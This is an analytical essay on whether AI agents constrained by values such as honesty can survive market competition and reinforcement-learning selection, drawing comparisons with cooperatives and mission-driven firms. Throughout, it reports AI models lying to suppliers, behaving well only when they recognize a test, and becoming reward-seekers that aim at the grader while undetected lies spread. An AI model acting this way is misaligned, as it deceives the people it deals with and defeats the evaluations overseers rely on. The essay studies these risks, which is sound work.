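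Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform stricter ones, even if some developers build agents that care about people. The most important step in the argument is that a weaker constraint leaves an agent more options. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can and more. It may rarely use the extra options, but it will do better whenever one of them gives it an advantage.

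He also expects selection to work much faster on AI than on living things, since millions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. That speed would make small disadvantages serious. In an earlier example, after fifty years, or fifty rounds of reinvestment, a firm that earned 9% a year was still 63% as large as a rival that earned 10%. If companies reviewed their agents every month, and the constrained agent lost the same ground in each review, it would fall to 63% of its rival's size in about four years and to less than half a percent in fifty. But faster rounds do harm only if each one brings the full disadvantage, since twelve monthly reviews that each bring a twelfth of it add up to roughly one yearly review.

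AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Part of it is a one-time cost, such as safety training. If that training costs $50 million, it adds 5 cents to each task when the model does a billion tasks, and half a cent when it does ten billion. The rest recurs with every task. An agent that turns down deals worth 2% of its income loses that 2% however many copies are running. Growth therefore lowers the cost of safety training per task but doesn't reduce the share of income lost by refusing profitable actions.

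*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people, even without hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that has held so far.

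The argument about extra options leaves out how other people respond to them. A client who knows that an agent will cheat when cheating is profitable may refuse to hire it. Andon Labs' results also give the argument little support, since the models that lied to suppliers did not consistently earn more than those that didn't.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more hopeful possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If an AI with bad aims controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, people with well-behaved AI systems could gain influence with a plan similar to the AI's, whatever that plan is. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the underlying argument. If the humans split into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, and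 humans should keep 99%.

An AI agent with a mission can grow as fast as one that only wants to grow if the influence it gains is flexible, like money or computing power, so the agent can decide later how to use it. For example, an agent that wants to cure diseases can build data centers just as fast and pay for cures afterward. This matches Blume and Easley's result that what owners like to consume doesn't affect their survival.

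Strategy stealing, or copying a competitor's plan, works better for agents that differ in their goals than for agents that are constrained in how they act. An agent whose goal is to end malaria can copy any plan that makes money, but an agent that refuses to lie cannot copy a plan that depends on lying. The second agent's prospects depend on how many of the best plans involve lying and on what the honest alternatives earn.

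The assumption also requires well-behaved systems to be as capable as their rivals, so the alignment tax must be close to zero. Suppose the human groups' resources grow by 8% a year and the AI's by 10%. Starting from 1%, the AI would need about 250 years to catch up with all the humans together. If it gained as much on them each month as it does here each year, it would need about 21 years. A large head start gives people time, which they could use to reduce the tax.

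People also have to try to keep their influence. An owner who hands a business to whichever agent makes the most money, without checking its other goals, shifts resources from humans to AIs. So does an owner who cares little about the distant future and spends what a rival would invest.

In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that even if developers learned to give AI any values they liked, agents that value beauty or the relief of suffering might still lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth for its own sake. An agent that spends 5% of its resources each year on the things it values would have about 8% as much as an otherwise identical locust after fifty years. It could avoid this by postponing the spending, but it would then do no more good than the locust during those fifty years.

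### What clients will pay for trust

Frank argued that firms can profit from being unable to cheat, and the same could be true of AI agents. Suppose an unconstrained agent does work worth $104 a day and a constrained one does work worth $100. If the client trusts only the constrained agent and pays someone $10 a day to check on the other, the unconstrained agent is worth $94 a day, $6 less than the constrained one.

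This works only if the client can tell the two agents apart. Otherwise the client must either check both, which leaves $94 with the unconstrained agent and $90 with the constrained one, or check neither, which leaves $104 and $100. In both cases the constrained agent loses by $4.

Clients may be able to judge an agent better than a job applicant. They can test it on thousands of trial tasks, and since copies of one model behave much alike, the results are good evidence about every copy they hire. However, some models in Andon Labs' tests recognized that they were in a simulation. An agent that behaves well only when tested would pass the trial and cheat afterward.

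Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives a practical reason why clients might value constraints. Companies that build software on AI models assume the models will refuse blatantly harmful requests, so a company that switched to a model without such refusals might have to build its own filters. The argument is plausible, but it includes no figures for what clients would pay and covers only the ways companies already use AI.

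The record of human organizations also provides little evidence about how an agent should treat people other than its client. Forethought describes these norms as unsettled, and gives the example of an AI vending-machine operator that may either be far too generous with people who ask nicely or drive an extremely hard bargain. This matters because the client chooses the agent and may gain when the agent lies to a supplier. Honesty toward suppliers will be profitable only if they can recognize honest agents and offer them better terms.

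### Selection during training

Selection begins during training, before any client sees an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes the habits that raise the score more common in the model's answers, much as profitable policies become more common among firms.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which parts of training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same total computing power favors habits that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and aims for that.

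A toy model in *Physics of RL* helps explain why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick that works on only one task gets 5 units of reinforcement from that task. Thinking about the grader gets 1 unit from the same task, plus 0.1 from every other task because the habit carries over. With one training task, the trick gets more reinforcement, by 5 units to 1. With 41 tasks the two are equal, and with 100 tasks thinking about the grader gets 10.9 units to the trick's 5. The result depends on how much each habit carries over, which researchers would have to measure in real models.

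The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a model, uses an equation from population genetics to predict such changes. If p is the share of answers that show a behavior, its log-odds are L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and after each batch of training they change by

ΔL = κη × g

Here κη is a constant that describes how fast the model learns, and g measures how much better the behavior scores than the alternatives, in standard deviations. If κη × g is 0.01, a behavior that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them after about 460 batches, and one that starts in 0.01% takes about 920. The developers estimated the constant from a single training run, and the equation then predicted how far misbehavior would fall when they changed the scoring. If they changed the scoring so that κη × g became −0.01, a behavior in 30% of answers would drop to under 1% in 400 batches.

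The developer largely decides which behavior scores well, whereas no one sets how profitable honesty is in a market. A developer who wants an honest agent therefore has a tool that founders of cooperatives never had. But the grader can penalize only the lies it detects, and undetected lies that raise the score will spread. El and Zou's models became more deceptive in this way, although nobody had asked them to deceive.

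Geodesic, a research group, argues in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's common traits even more common, so the traits a developer instills beforehand also shape the result. In the Beam example, too, an honest habit is much harder to displace if it starts out common.

The evidence that real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught them that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This suggests that the effect depends on how the developer trains the model, though it doesn't refute the original result.

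Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* widens the category of reward-seekers to include AI systems with closely related motives, which may also pose a risk. An agent that aimed to be chosen would keep its promises only as long as keeping them helped it get chosen, like a company that adopts a mission for the publicity.

### Firms and agents compared

| Feature | Organizations with a mission | Value-constrained AI agents |
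|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Customers, workers, lenders and investors | Developers during training, then companies that deploy agents, then their customers |
| How a type multiplies | Founders raise money and recruit people, over months or years | Companies run more copies, at the cost of computing power |
| Who can cover the cost of a constraint | Workers, customers, owners or donors | Clients, developers or donors |
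| How the mission is lost | Votes, sales, new members or managers | Retraining, new instructions or a switch to another model |
| Whom the law can punish | The organization and its managers | The companies and people behind the agent |

Because developers and deployers make most of the choices, a few decisions can determine whether a whole type of agent spreads or disappears. It took thousands of separate groups to found Italy's 25,000 worker cooperatives. A cloud provider could put a constrained agent into as many businesses in a day by making it the default, and could remove it just as quickly.

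Worker cooperatives are rare mainly because founders have to find colleagues who can put up capital, such as twenty people with $50,000 each. Copying AI agents cheaply would remove this obstacle. But building a leading model costs much more than starting a cooperative, so only a few developers decide which values the copies have.

Constrained AI agents are hurt most by having no wage to give up. In the earlier example of a constraint that cost a firm 3% of revenue, workers' lower pay covered more than half of the cost. Each copy of an AI agent needs the same computing power whether or not it shares the mission. Without the workers' contribution, the firm loses 1.5% of revenue and would have to charge customers 2.5% extra, instead of 1%, to break even. The developer's human staff might accept less pay to work for a careful company, but their pay is a small part of the cost of running millions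 of copies.

Strict rules would not screen agents as they screened the members of religious communes, because an agent doesn't decide whether to join.

An owner can also end an agent's mission far more easily than members can end a cooperative's. Building societies needed a vote of their members to become banks, but a company can change an agent's instructions from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught" by editing one line, if the underlying model will obey. Customers may not notice, because the change involves no sale or new legal form.

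Forethought argues that in practice AI behavior is harder to change. A developer has to get many departments to agree on new principles. Users object when a familiar model behaves differently, and might protest or switch providers if it dropped a standard they cared about, such as political impartiality. New models also learn from text that older ones produced, and in some experiments they picked up the older model's intentions even after researchers had filtered out the examples that displayed them. But Forethought also says developers can probably retrain specific, easily noticed behaviors without much trouble. Inertia is therefore weak protection for a rule like "pay every valid refund" and somewhat better protection for a general disposition to be honest.

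Retraining is also easier to undo than a sale. The converted building societies can't be given back to their members, but a developer who has kept the old version of a model can restore it the same day. A stored model also stays available with its values unchanged, whereas the kibbutz founders were succeeded by grandchildren who were less idealistic.

Law is the one protection that could work at least as well for agents as for firms. An agent has no property to lose and can't go to prison, so a penalty has to fall on the company that built or deployed it. Small fines won't deter an agent that breaks the law whenever the profit exceeds the fine. But misconduct is easier to discover when many copies of an agent commit it. Suppose each hidden overcharge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming to light. A shopkeeper who overcharges 100 times has about a 1% chance of being discovered. If 50,000 shops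 use the same agent and each copy overcharges 100 times, it is practically certain that at least one overcharge will be discovered, and investigators can then test the same model elsewhere.

A government can enforce such a law only against competitors within its reach. Someone abroad can remove the constraints from a model with downloadable weights and run it. The businesses that gain most from weak constraints are the most likely to do so.

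### Which findings carry over

| Finding about organizations | Does it apply to AI agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint lasts if someone willingly covers its cost | Yes, with a change | Clients and developers must pay the share that workers paid |
| Worker cooperatives close less often than conventional firms | No | Part of the advantage comes from steady jobs and flexible pay |
| Cooperatives are rare because few people found them | Yes, with a change | A few developers and deployers decide how many copies run |
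| Excluding a small part of the market costs a fund little | Yes, with a change | Agents can also refuse a few deals cheaply, but honesty affects every negotiation |
| The benefit corporation form binds companies only loosely | Yes | A published list of an agent's values doesn't stop its owner from changing them |
| Strict rules help religious communes last | No | Agents don't choose whether to join |
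| Members and owners end missions when they gain from it | Yes, and more strongly | Changing an agent takes less time and fewer people |
| Non-profit hospitals drop unprofitable care when rivals do | Yes | Developers also watch their rivals and can copy them faster |
| Foundation-owned companies close less often | Yes, with a change | The foundation would need control over training and instructions |

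The mostly negative findings about organizations losing their missions apply best to AI agents, because they concern the people in charge, and people are still in charge of AI agents. The encouraging survival rates apply least, since cooperatives and abbeys survive partly because their members work for less.

The change in the last row is easy to underestimate. A foundation that owns an AI company's shares, or a trust that elects its directors, can prevent a sale but may still miss a change in how the grader scores lies during training. To protect an agent's values as Italian law protects a cooperative's reserves, a guardian would have to approve changes to training, or at least test each new model against the old one.

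### Surviving, keeping values and having enough influence

Survival is an odd measure for AI agents. A copy may run for a few minutes, and developers regularly replace their models with newer ones. A line of models, in which each new one takes over the work of the last, can survive for decades while its values change completely. Survival rates would therefore mean even less for models than they do for cooperatives.

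A line of models can also survive and keep its values without having much influence. A developer could serve a few charities and cautious banks with an honest agent for years, while other agents handled the rest of the economy. Uruguay's cooperatives are in a similar position, because they are durable but rare.

The entry-and-exit formula for cooperatives still gives a rough estimate of constrained agents' share of contracts if we treat each new contract as a founding. If constrained agents win 5% of new contracts and clients drop them at 0.71 times the usual rate, they will settle at about 7% of all contracts. Client loyalty raises their share, but winning new contracts matters more. If a large provider made a constrained agent the default and it won 60% of new contracts, its share would eventually reach about 68%.

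The market share constrained agents need depends on the harm. If unconstrained agents cheat in 10% of their deals and constrained agents never cheat, cheating falls to 7% of all deals when constrained agents handle 30% of them, and to 1% when they handle 90%. Each additional client therefore reduces the harm. But a single unconstrained agent might be able to carry out a serious attack on a power grid, even if constrained agents held 90% of the market and refused to take part. Preventing that kind of harm depends on laws and security measures that also cover unconstrained agents.
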